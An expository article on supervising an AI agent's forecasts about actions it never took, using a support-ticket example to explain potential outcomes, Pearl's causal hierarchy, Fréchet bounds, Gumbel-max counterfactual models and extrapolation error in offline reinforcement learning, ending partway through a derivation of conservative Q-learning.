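# Supervising an agent's beliefs about actions it never took

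## What a decision log records and what it leaves out

In computer science, an agent is a system that observes a situation and picks an action. It may be a program that places advertisements, a robot, or a language model that answers customers and operates software for them. To pick well, it needs to forecast what each available action would lead to. Engineers train and check forecasts by comparing them with what happened, but an agent's record contains only the outcome of the action it took. The record looks the same whether the agent's forecasts for the other actions were excellent or absurd. Medicine and education have the same difficulty, since a patient gets one treatment and a pupil one curriculum, and statisticians who worked on such cases supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem.

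An imaginary support agent handles customers' tickets. On each ticket it can ask the customer a question, give a refund or close the account. Its log covers 10,000 tickets. The agent asked a question on 9,000 of them, and 6,300 of those ended up resolved (70%). It gave a refund on the other 1,000, and 800 of those ended up resolved (80%). It never closed an account.

The *situation* $x$ is the information the agent had when it chose, such as the customer's message and the order history. The *action* $a$ is what it did, and the *outcome* $y$ is 1 if the ticket was eventually resolved and 0 if not. A *policy* is the rule, often a random one, that an agent uses to pick an action in a situation, and the *logging policy* is the policy that made the choices in the log. An action's *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy chose it in a given situation. If the support agent used the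 same probabilities on every ticket, the propensities were 0.9 for asking, 0.1 for refunding and 0 for closing. A real agent would refund some kinds of ticket more readily than others, so its propensities would differ from ticket to ticket.

In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, a paper on learning from logs, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) assume that each record has four entries: the input, the system's output, the feedback on that output, and its propensity, meaning the probability that the system would choose it. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted the contents of agent logs into execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata (timestamps, token counts, cost), reasoning, and permissions. These categories include information that the four entries lack, but none covers the probability of the agent's choice or the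 options it passed over. An agent's written reasoning may mention a rejected option, such as a refund, and why the agent decided against it, but Wang and colleagues found that fewer logging systems keep reasoning than keep inputs and outputs. Even a full transcript of the reasoning would show only what the agent expected from a refund, not what would have happened.

### Explicit and emergent beliefs

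A *belief about consequences* is a forecast $b(y \mid x, a)$, the probability the agent gives to outcome $y$ if it takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The support agent has three of these beliefs on every ticket, one per option, but the log contains only the outcome of the option it took, so we can compare only one belief with what happened.

Some agents compute such forecasts openly. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the advertising system of the Bing search engine, in which a statistical model outputs a click probability for each selected ad in each position it might occupy. The engine multiplies each probability by the advertiser's bid and looks for the page layout with the highest total. The user sees only one layout, so the clicks are evidence only about the ads shown, in the positions where they appeared. These forecasts are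 *explicit* beliefs because the system outputs them. A language model's statement of what an action would do is also an explicit belief, though a less dependable guide to the model's behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model gpt-oss-20b on moving through a grid of walls and open cells drawn in text. In three cases that the paper singles out, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but walked into the wall anyway.

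An *emergent* belief is one that a network forms without being trained to. It has no output of its own, but sits in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an action. Researchers look for such a belief with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given quantity from the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies probes to an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, without a model of the game to consult. The probes, some with only 160 parameters, look for the squares the agent will step onto later and the directions in which it will push the boxes. Together they decode the agent's internal plan, but they do not yet reveal what it expected from the pushes it decided against.

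*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a related finding for off-the-shelf language models that read sequences from a random process with a hidden state. Linear probes could recover from the models' activations the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. These probabilities amount to a belief about the current state, which is one part of a belief about consequences. As Okcu and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that the information is available in the network, but not that the network uses it when it acts.

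*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) provides some evidence that language models misjudge the effects of actions never taken. It tests them on predicting what happens in settings with several actors. Models fine-tuned for this task misjudge those effects far less once they also receive the other actors' actions. Part of the work uses the board game Diplomacy, where a game engine can execute any orders the agent considers and reveal bad forecasts, but the support agent has no such engine.

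### One outcome per case

Statisticians describe the gap with *potential outcomes*. Each ticket $i$ has three numbers, $Y_i(\text{ask})$, $Y_i(\text{refund})$ and $Y_i(\text{close})$, which are the results it would have under each action, whether or not the agent took that action. If $A_i$ is the action the agent took, then of the three, the log contains only $Y_i(A_i)$. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and to Donald Rubin's papers of the 1970s. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave the gap its usual name, the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Nobody can observe the results of two treatments on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of one relative to the other on that unit.

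The key word is "observe". Holland contrasts a light switch with a schoolchild. Someone who flicks a switch believes they know both results, on and off, because they assume the room has not changed in any relevant way since a moment ago. That assumption would be doubtful if the light had been flickering beforehand. It fails for a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, because the same child cannot then spend the same year on the old one. Tickets are more like the child's case, because a customer who has received a refund is no longer in the same position as when they were waiting for it.

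Written out, the log is a table with holes in it. The first rows might look like this:

| Ticket | Action taken | Y(ask) | Y(refund) | Y(close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask | 1 | ? | ? |
| 2 | ask | 0 | ? | ? |
| 3 | refund | ? | 1 | ? |
| 4 | ask | 1 | ? | ? |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Filled cells, all 10,000 tickets | | 9,000 (6,300 resolved) | 1,000 (800 resolved) | 0 |
| Empty cells, all 10,000 tickets | | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

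The table has 30,000 cells, and 20,000 of them are empty. Ding and Li note that with two treatments, at least half of the potential outcomes are missing by design. With three options, two thirds are missing, and for an agent that can write any reply, nearly all are. No row has two filled cells, so the data contain no information about how the outcomes of different actions are related. The log would look the same whether a refund succeeds on exactly the tickets where a question fails or both succeed on the same easy tickets.

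Drawing the table requires assuming that each cell has one definite value. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails if "refund" covers both five dollars and five hundred, or if a refund to one customer leads others to complain.

Holland describes two ways round the fundamental problem. One is to assume that two cases are alike enough for the result of one to stand in for the missing result of the other, as the person at the light switch does. The other is to estimate an average over many cases instead of a result for one. The 80% for refunds is such an average, taken over the 1,000 tickets that got a refund. Applying it to the other 9,000 assumes that the agent did not choose refunds for tickets that were easier to resolve anyway. If it did, and the reason for its choice is also missing from the log, the problem is called *confounding*. Both methods rest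 on assumptions that the data usually cannot test.

### Rejected actions and never-taken actions

An empty cell in the refund column looks the same as one in the close column, but the refund column has 1,000 filled cells and the close column has none. On the other 9,000 tickets, the refund was a *rejected action*, meaning one that was available and chosen on other tickets but not on these. Someone estimating how a refund would have gone on ticket 1 can at least look at the 1,000 refunds and argue about how much ticket 1 resembles those cases. Closing the account is a *never-taken action*, meaning one with no logged instance in any comparable situation, so the log has no cases to compare with ticket 1.

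Under that definition, whether an action counts as never taken depends on which cases are comparable. If all 1,000 refunds went to orders under fifty dollars, then refunding a two-thousand-dollar order is in effect a never-taken action too, regardless of the overall count.

In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) study logging policies that give some actions zero probability in some situations. They estimate the average outcomes missing from the log by looking at the border where the policy switches from one action to another. If the agent refunds every order below $50 and none above, orders at $49 and $51 are probably much alike, so the result of refunding the first can inform a belief about refunding the second. Extending that belief to the $2,000 order requires assuming that the average difference between the two actions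 is the same everywhere. The method also needs each action to occur somewhere in the log, so it can't be used for closing accounts, which the agent has never done.

### Why a longer log does not help

Running the support agent for longer doesn't fill the gaps in its log. If it handles 100,000 tickets instead of 10,000, in the same proportions, the log will contain 90,000 questions, 10,000 refunds and no closures. The estimates for the actions it took become more precise, with the standard error of the 80% figure falling from about 1.3 percentage points to about 0.4. But two thirds of the cells are still empty, including the same two for every old ticket, and the number of empty cells in the close column has grown from 10,000 to 100,000.

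Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the full distribution of the recorded data determines it uniquely. If a quantity isn't identified, collecting more of the same data won't settle it. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem arises in language-model systems that pass a task through a planner, two executors, a verifier and a summariser. Logs of complete runs don't identify how the reward would change if a component, such as the verifier, were skipped. Any distribution of these logs could come from a world where skipping the verifier never changes the reward or from one where skipping it lowers the reward on some tasks. A learner that sees only the logs can't tell which world it is in without an assumption that relates the unseen reward to the recorded one.

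The same argument applies to the support agent. Closing the account might have resolved all 10,000 tickets or none of them, and in either case the log would show 6,300 successes from 9,000 questions and 800 from 1,000 refunds. Xu and colleagues call the problem they found a "supervision gap" and fill it by rerunning the same tasks with one component removed, which adds outcomes of a different kind rather than more of the same kind.

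A log can contain no account closures even when the agent's propensity to close accounts is above zero. If the agent closed accounts with probability 1 in 10,000 per ticket, a log of 10,000 tickets would still contain no closures about 37% of the time, though a longer log would eventually contain some. The support agent's propensity is exactly zero, so a log of any length would contain none.

### The contrast with ordinary labels

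The most familiar kind of machine learning does not have this problem. Suppose a classifier sorts the same tickets by topic into billing, delivery and account access, and a person has labelled ticket 1 "billing". The correct values for the classifier's three forecasts are then 1, 0 and 0, so that one label is enough to score all of them. The same label would work if the classifier had guessed "delivery", and it will work for any classifier trained later. When the support agent asks a question on ticket 1 and the ticket ends up resolved, however, the row for that ticket is 1, unknown, unknown. That row can't be used to score a new agent that would issue a refund instead.

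Feedback that covers only the chosen option is called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine, whose player learns what the pulled arm paid but not what the others would have paid. Swaminathan and Joachims describe a log of such feedback as both biased, because it over-represents the actions the old policy favoured, and incomplete. Importance weights, which count rare choices more heavily, can correct the bias where the old policy's probability of choosing an action was above zero. They cannot supply the missing feedback, and if the old policy left some outputs unexplored, there are cases in which learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

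Bandit feedback can lead to more mistakes even when a learner is free to experiment. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) considers a learner that guesses a label each round and finds out only whether the guess was right. Against an adversary that adapts to its guesses, the best achievable number of mistakes can grow by a factor of up to roughly the number of labels, compared with a learner that sees the correct label each time. The learner with bandit feedback still has two advantages over anyone working from the support log. It can try another label in the next round, and a correct guess rules out all the other labels. A resolved ticket doesn't rule out the other actions, because a refund might have resolved it too.

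Supervising the belief $b(y \mid x, \text{refund})$ on a ticket where the agent asked a question requires the agent's forecast, either given as an output or read from its activations, and some reason to think that the agent's choices depend on it. It also requires an outcome to compare with the forecast, from a refund in that situation or a similar one. The log has 1,000 outcomes that followed refunds, but they all come from other tickets, so using them requires an assumption about which tickets are similar. The log has no outcomes for closing the account. Getting one requires either actually closing an account or using a substitute, such as a simulation, a model or an expert, whose accuracy also needs checking.

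## Three different questions about an action not taken

"What would have happened with a refund?" can mean three different things. A manager thinking of replacing the support agent's policy with a new one, such as giving a refund on half of all tickets, wants to know what share of all tickets the new policy would resolve (a *policy average*). When the agent gets a new ticket, it needs to know how often refunds resolve tickets like that one (an *action average*). A customer whose ticket stayed unresolved after the agent asked a question wants to know whether a refund would have resolved that ticket (a *single case*).

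The action average is $P(Y(\text{refund})=1 \mid x)$, and a belief about consequences is a forecast of it. The policy average follows from the action averages once we know how often each situation comes up:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(Y(a)=1\mid x)$$

If asking a question resolves 70% of tickets and giving a refund resolves 80%, a policy that picks between them by coin flip resolves 75%. For a single ticket where the agent asked and the question failed, the probability that a refund would have worked is $P(Y(\text{refund})=1 \mid x, A=\text{ask}, Y(\text{ask})=0)$. The agent couldn't have used that failure when it chose, because it hadn't asked the question yet.

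### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. *Association* covers what one observation suggests about another, such as whether a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* covers what happens if someone acts, such as by doubling a price. Old sales figures aren't enough to answer this, because the shop may have raised its prices under different market conditions. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(a))$ for the probability of $y$ when someone sets the action to $a$, to distinguish it from $P(y \mid a)$, the frequency of $y$ among cases where $a$ happened to occur. *Counterfactual* questions look back from a known result. An example is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and his two years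 of college.

The 80% in the support log is an association. The questions about policy averages and action averages are interventional, and the question about a single case is counterfactual.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the gap between association and intervention with a sports example. Half of the players and half of the goalies are healthy. Players near the goal shoot only if they are healthy, and they score only if they are healthy and the goalie is not. A coach who can't see the players' health will find that half of all close-range shots go in. But if the coach orders everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter will score, and none of those who would otherwise have held back will. A player who knows their own health doesn't face this problem. Schulte and Poupart argue that the same is true of an agent that learns online from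 its own actions, since it has access to whatever caused its choices. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) likewise places multi-armed bandits, whose learner chooses the arm itself, at the level of intervention.

| Question | Quantity | Data that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy average | $V(\pi)$ | Outcomes from running the policy, or a suitable log of another policy, reweighted |
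| Action average | $P(Y(a)=1 \mid x)$ | Outcomes of $a$ in situations like $x$, with the choice randomised or every confounding factor recorded |
| Single case | $P(Y(a)=1 \mid x, A=a', Y(a')=0)$ | In general, no set of outcomes with one action per case, unless an assumption links the outcomes of different actions |

Pearl holds that data from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). For almost all causal models (in a technical sense), data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels, and neither more data from that level nor more computing time changes that.

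### Why a perfect experiment leaves the single case open

Suppose the support agent flips a fair coin on every ticket to choose between a question and a refund, and does this for as many tickets as anyone likes. Nobody interferes with the coin and no record goes missing. Here are two worlds in which it might be working:

| Kind of ticket | Y(ask) | Y(refund) | Share in the matching world | Share in the opposite world |
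|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either action works | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Only a question works | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Only a refund works | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Each action succeeds half the time in both worlds. The experiment produces four kinds of record (question or refund, resolved or not), and each makes up a quarter of the data in either world, so no statistical test can tell the worlds apart. But when a question has failed, a refund would never have worked in the matching world and would always have worked in the opposite one.

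*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recasts the hierarchy in terms of potential outcomes. In those terms, the average outcome of an action depends only on that action's column of the table, while the answer about a single case depends on how the columns are related. That relationship can't be determined when each row has only one filled cell.

If the agent could recognise the kind of ticket in advance, the kind would be part of the situation $x$. Every success rate given $x$ would be 0 or 1, and the action averages would also give the answer for the single case. So the difficulty comes from the variation that $x$ doesn't explain.

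### Bounds for the support agent

The data can still rule some answers out. Assume the agent in the running example chose at random, with the same propensities on every ticket, and ignore sampling error. Then a question would resolve 70% of all tickets and a refund 80%. Let $q$ be the share of tickets on which a question fails and a refund works. The four shares must add up to those two rates:

| | Refund works | Refund fails | Total |
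|---|---|---|---|
| Question works | $0.8-q$ | $q-0.1$ | 0.7 |
| Question fails | $q$ | $0.3-q$ | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Questions fail on 30% of tickets, and dividing by 0.3 gives the customer's answer:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\;\le\; P(Y(\text{refund})=1 \mid A=\text{ask},\,Y(\text{ask})=0)\;\le\; 1$$

Of the 2,700 tickets on which a question failed, a refund would have resolved at least 900 and possibly all of them. These limits are an instance of the *Fréchet bounds*, which hold for any two events $A$ and $B$:

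$$\max(0,\,P(A)+P(B)-1)\;\le\; P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min(P(A),\,P(B))$$

Every value of $q$ in the range gives a valid table, so the bounds can't be tightened without further information. For closing the account, even the action average is missing, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived such bounds for a range of questions about necessary and sufficient causes, using experimental data, observational data or both. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that these bounds require no assumptions about the causal structure except that it agrees with the data, and that partial knowledge of the structure can narrow them.

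A better description of the situation can also narrow the range. Suppose half the tickets are about late deliveries, and for those a question works 50% of the time and a refund 90%. For the other half, a question works 90% of the time and a refund 70%. The overall rates are still 70% and 80%, but the Fréchet bounds now put $q$ between 0.4 and 0.5 for deliveries and between 0 and 0.1 for the rest, so the overall $q$ is at least 0.2. When a question fails, the probability that a refund would have worked is now between 2/3 and 1, rather than between 1/3 and 1. That probability is between 0.8 and 1 for a delivery ticket, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for any other ticket.

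### Choosing a point with a structural causal model

A *structural causal model* turns the range into a single number by adding a mechanism, a fixed function $Y=f(a,u)$ that determines the outcome from the action $a$ and a hidden variable $u$, which stands for everything about the ticket that the log omits. To answer a counterfactual question, one finds the values of $u$ that fit the recorded outcome, changes the action, and runs the function again with those values.

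Let $u$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tickets, and suppose a question works when $u$ is at most 0.7 and a refund works when $u$ is at most 0.8. If a question failed, $u$ was above 0.7, and a refund would have worked on a third of those tickets. Now suppose a refund works whenever $u$ is above 0.2. It still works 80% of the time, but it would have worked on every ticket where a question failed. The two mechanisms fit any experiment equally well, but they put the chance that a refund would have worked after a failed question at opposite ends of the range, one third and 1.

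Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a mechanism that handles any number of outcomes. For each possible outcome $j$ it adds random noise to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs:

$$Y=\arg\max_j\,\{\log P(Y=j\mid x,a)+g_j\},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each $u_j$ is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the resulting $g_j$ follows a Gumbel distribution. The counterfactual keeps noise values consistent with what happened and replaces the original probabilities with those for the other action.

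Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism because it has a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Let $p$ be the outcome probabilities under the action taken and $p'$ those under the alternative. When outcome $i$ has occurred, a different outcome $j$ could have occurred under the alternative only if $p'_j/p_j$ is larger than $p'_i/p_i$, meaning that the switch makes $j$ more likely relative to $i$. Moving from a question to a refund multiplies the probability of success by 0.8/0.7 and the probability of failure by 0.2/0.3. The first factor is larger, so a refund might have succeeded where the question failed, but the "question works, refund fails" share is zero. This makes $q$ 0.1 and the answer 1/3, the bottom of the range.

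That is a strong claim about customers. Some may want their money back and have no patience for questions, while others want the product and would be annoyed by a refund. The answer also depends on what $x$ includes. The same model gives 2/3 instead of 1/3 if we apply it separately to the deliveries and the rest.

Checking averages won't expose a wrong mechanism. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the single-case answers over the recorded cases gives the policy average. Under the first mechanism above, a refund works in all of the 70% of cases that a question resolves and in a third of the rest, for a total of 80%. Under the second, it works in 5/7 of that 70% and in all of the rest, which is also 80%.

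Their own test, on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, used individual cases to find faults in a policy. They hid two variables, glucose and diabetes, from the model that produced a new treatment policy. Standard estimates rated this policy above the old one, although it was worse, and the counterfactual average was just as optimistic. But the model also picked out the 10% of cases in which a patient had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy. A reviewer who checked one of these cases against the full record found that the counterfactual was false and that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

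In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) return to calculating ranges of probabilities instead of single values. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. The paper gives exact formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of each move across all compatible causal models. With no further assumptions, these formulas give the support agent the same range of 1/3 to 1.

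They then add two assumptions. The first is stability, imposed only for the outcome that occurred, which leaves the range unchanged here. The second is that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely under the new action than it is on average under that action. If a question failed to resolve a ticket, a refund then has at most its usual 80% chance of resolving it, so the range becomes 1/3 to 0.8. The second assumption therefore rules out the opposite world, where a failed question is the best possible sign that a refund would work.

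The ranges matter more in more random environments. In a grid-navigation task where moves usually went as intended, Lally and colleagues found an average width of 0.10 without the extra assumptions. In a noisier version the width was 0.65, and adding both assumptions only reduced it to 0.55. Policies planned against the worst case in the range had better worst-case results than Gumbel-max policies in all five test settings, as they were designed to. On one sepsis case that had ended badly, though, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The method also treats the transition probabilities as known, which an agent with an incomplete log can't do.

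### Does an agent need the single case?

There is a good argument that it doesn't. An agent choosing an action doesn't know how it will turn out, so it can only go by averages for similar situations. In both the matching and opposite worlds, every policy that can't recognise the kind of ticket resolves exactly half the tickets. Schulte and Poupart separate "what-if" questions, which exclude the recorded outcome, from "hindsight" questions, which include it, and only what-if questions are needed to improve a policy. They add that hindsight has played little part in reinforcement learning. The statistician Philip Dawid went further and doubted that counterfactual questions are meaningful at all, a view that Bareinboim and colleagues mention but don't share.

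Choices that seem to require hindsight often don't. Suppose the agent has asked a question that failed to resolve the ticket, and it is now deciding whether to try a refund. The failed question is part of the current situation, and an experiment can measure how well refunds work in that situation. The result may differ from what a refund would have done at the start, before the customer had waited.

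The argument does assume that only the average result counts. Replacing all questions with refunds raises the resolution rate by 10 points. From the table of shares, that could mean helping 10% of customers and harming none, or helping 30% and harming 20%. A customer is harmed here if a question would have resolved their ticket and a refund doesn't. The action averages don't show which is true, and this may matter to a company that thinks harming a customer is worse than failing to help one. For the same reason, the value of learning more about each ticket before acting is uncertain, since an agent that always knew which action would work could resolve anywhere from 80% to 100% of tickets.

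Blame depends directly on the single case. As Pearl describes it, a civil court finds a defendant to blame for an injury if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. When a question failed, the chance that a refund would have worked is between 1/3 and 1. That range includes 1/2, so the log can't show whether the agent's choice was to blame. When a refund worked, the chance that a question would have failed is $q/0.8$, which is between 1/8 and 3/8, so the log does show that the refund was probably unnecessary.

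Regret has the same structure, since it compares what happened with what would have happened in the same case under a different choice. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) applies this comparison to whole sequences of decisions, including some in data from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its algorithm looks for a few changed actions that would have led to a better result, and uses the Gumbel-max model to choose among the possible answers. A therapist who reads such an explanation relies on the stability assumption as well as on the patient's record.

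Supervisors can use outcomes to correct an agent's estimates of how well each action works on average much more precisely than its verdicts on single cases. If the support agent reviews its 2,700 failed questions and judges the chance that a refund would have worked to be 20% on average, the data show that it is wrong, but an average of 40% or 95% would be consistent with the data.

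## Why training gives beliefs about rejected actions no target

An *outcome model* is a fitted function that takes a situation and an action and predicts the outcome in one step. The simplest one for the support agent ignores differences between tickets and keeps a table with one forecast per action: $b(\text{ask})$, $b(\text{refund})$ and $b(\text{close})$. Suppose a programmer sets all three to 50% and then trains the model on the log.

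Training goes through the tickets one at a time and penalises the gap between forecast and outcome. The loss on ticket $i$ is

$$\ell_i=\tfrac12\,\big(y_i-b(a_i)\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the action the agent took. The forecasts for the other two actions don't appear in this formula, so changing them can't raise or lower the loss. With a step size $\eta$, the update is

$$b(a_i)\leftarrow b(a_i)+\eta\,\big(y_i-b(a_i)\big),\qquad b(a)\ \text{unchanged for } a\neq a_i$$

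On ticket 1 the agent asked a question and the ticket was resolved. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the forecast for asking rises from 50% to 55% and the other two stay at 50%. After enough passes through the log, with shrinking steps, the table contains 70% for asking, 80% for refunding and 50% for closing the account. The 50% is still the programmer's initial value, and an initial value of 99% would have stayed at 99%. The logarithmic loss, which engineers use more often for probabilities, also leaves the forecast for an action never taken unchanged, because it too contains only the forecast for the action taken.

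The refund forecast gets a target on 1,000 tickets, and because the table has only one refund entry, the result also applies to the other 9,000. If the table had a separate row for each kind of ticket, the refund forecast would still be 50% in every row where the agent never gave a refund.

### Forecasts that move without evidence

A neural network has no separate entry for each action. It computes all its forecasts from shared parameters, so training on questions and refunds also changes the forecast for closing an account. A linear model with two weights is enough to show how:

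$$b(a)=w_0\,\phi_0(a)+w_1\,\phi_1(a)$$

The features $\phi(a)$ are numbers that describe the action. Suppose an engineer codes asking as (1, 0), refunding as (1, 1) and closing as (1, 2), using the second number as a rough scale of how drastic the action is. Matching the logged rates of 70% for asking and 80% for refunding requires $w_0=0.7$ and $w_0+w_1=0.8$, so $w_1=0.1$, and the forecast for closing is $0.7+2\times0.1$, or 90%. Another engineer treats the second number as generosity and codes closing as (1, −1). The weights are the same, but the forecast for closing is now 60%. Both models match the log exactly, so the log can't be used to choose between them. The 30-point difference comes entirely from how the engineers coded closing. Coding it as (1, 4) would give 110%, which is not a valid probability.

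A single training step shows where the movement comes from. If the model's error on a ticket with action $a$ is $e=y-b(a)$, the step changes the forecast for any action $a'$ by

$$\Delta b(a')=\eta\,e\,\big(\phi(a)\cdot\phi(a')\big)$$

With the first coding, the product in brackets for a refund ticket is 1 for asking, 2 for refunding and 3 for closing. A successful refund therefore raises the forecast for closing 1.5 times as much as the forecast for refunding. With the second coding, the product for closing is zero, so refunds don't change that forecast. In a neural network, the gradients of the forecasts with respect to the parameters replace the features, and the product is called the *neural tangent kernel*.

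Outside their training data, real networks behave much like the linear model. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) discusses networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the range of their training data, these networks tend to continue in a straight line whatever trend they had at the edge. If that trend was upward, their forecasts keep rising for actions that nobody has tried.

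### How the maximum over actions finds the errors

An idle wrong forecast for closing accounts might do little harm, but an agent picks actions by comparing its forecasts, and some training methods also use the comparison to compute their targets. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns to choose actions that bring high total reward. *Offline* reinforcement learning does this from a fixed log, with no chance to collect more data. Many of its algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (the field's word for a situation). Rewards may arrive many steps later, so the algorithm builds a target from the logged reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and its own current estimates:

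$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This is the *Bellman target*. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Computing a target from other estimates is called *bootstrapping*. The log contains $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum is over every action available in $s'$, including actions missing from the log.

Suppose a ticket left unresolved comes back for a second round with the same three options. Resolving it earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. The current estimates for the second round are 70% for asking, 80% for refunding and, from the first linear model, 90% for closing. Every first-round action that led to a second round then gets a target of 90%. If no second-round action resolves more than 80% of tickets, that target is at least ten points too high. The error in the estimate for closing therefore causes an error in the estimate for asking, even though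 the log has plenty of data on asking.

Taking the maximum tends to pick an overestimate even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten never-taken actions would each resolve 60% of tickets, and each estimate is independently 20 points too high or 20 points too low with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is 80% is above 99.9%, and the maximum picks that one.

The process can also reinforce itself. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) describes a loop in which raising the estimates for logged actions also raises an overestimate nearby, because a network's output varies smoothly. In the linear model, suppose both rounds share the same weights and the estimate for closing sets the target for the refund estimate. Each step raises the refund estimate by two units and the closing estimate by three, so the gap between the refund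 estimate and its target grows.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls the underlying fault *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data. The paper proves that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log finds the optimal values for an altered world, where taking an unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table. The algorithm would therefore use the programmer's 50% as if it were a fact about closing accounts.

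They also ran three experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each experiment, an agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected:

| Data | What the second agent learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps by an agent with a lot of random noise added to its actions | Much worse than the first agent, with unstable estimates |
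| Concurrent | The same records as the first agent, as that agent collected them | Worse than the first agent in every trial |
| Imitation | A million steps by a trained expert | Soon took actions the expert never took, and estimates diverged |

The concurrent result is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Only the first agent acted on its own estimates, so when it overestimated an action, the data was likely to include that action's real result. The second agent's overestimates could persist because it never acted on them. The imitation result shows that good data doesn't prevent this either, because an expert's log contains few bad actions and so little evidence that they are bad.

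*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still start from this account, in which maximisation tends to favour unlogged actions with inflated estimates. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* measured how far the actions with the highest estimates lie from the logged ones. It fitted value estimates to the logged actions only, then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each state. In one Hopper dataset, the logged actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest the robot can perform, and the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95. In three other datasets, the logged average was between 0.81 and 0.84, and the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.98 or 0.99. Layer normalisation, a common stabilising technique,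 barely changed these figures.

### Pessimism lowers a belief by rule

Most remedies in offline reinforcement learning either keep the agent close to the logged actions or push down its estimates for the others. The second approach goes by the name of *pessimism*. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets it out, the algorithm replaces the estimate with a lower one,

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

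where the penalty $\Gamma$ is large if the data contain little about that action in that state.

*Conservative Q-learning* builds the penalty into the training loss. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that pushes down the estimates of actions the new policy would choose and pushes up those of actions in the log. For a single decision with no later steps, such as one support ticket, the loss is

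$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \mu(a)Q(a)-\sum_a\beta(a)Q(a)\Big)+\tfrac12\sum_a\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-\bar y(a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is how often the new policy would take an action, $\beta(a)$ is how often the log contains it, $\bar y(a)$ is its logged success rate, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for any action in the log,

$$Q(a)=\bar y(a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\Big)$$

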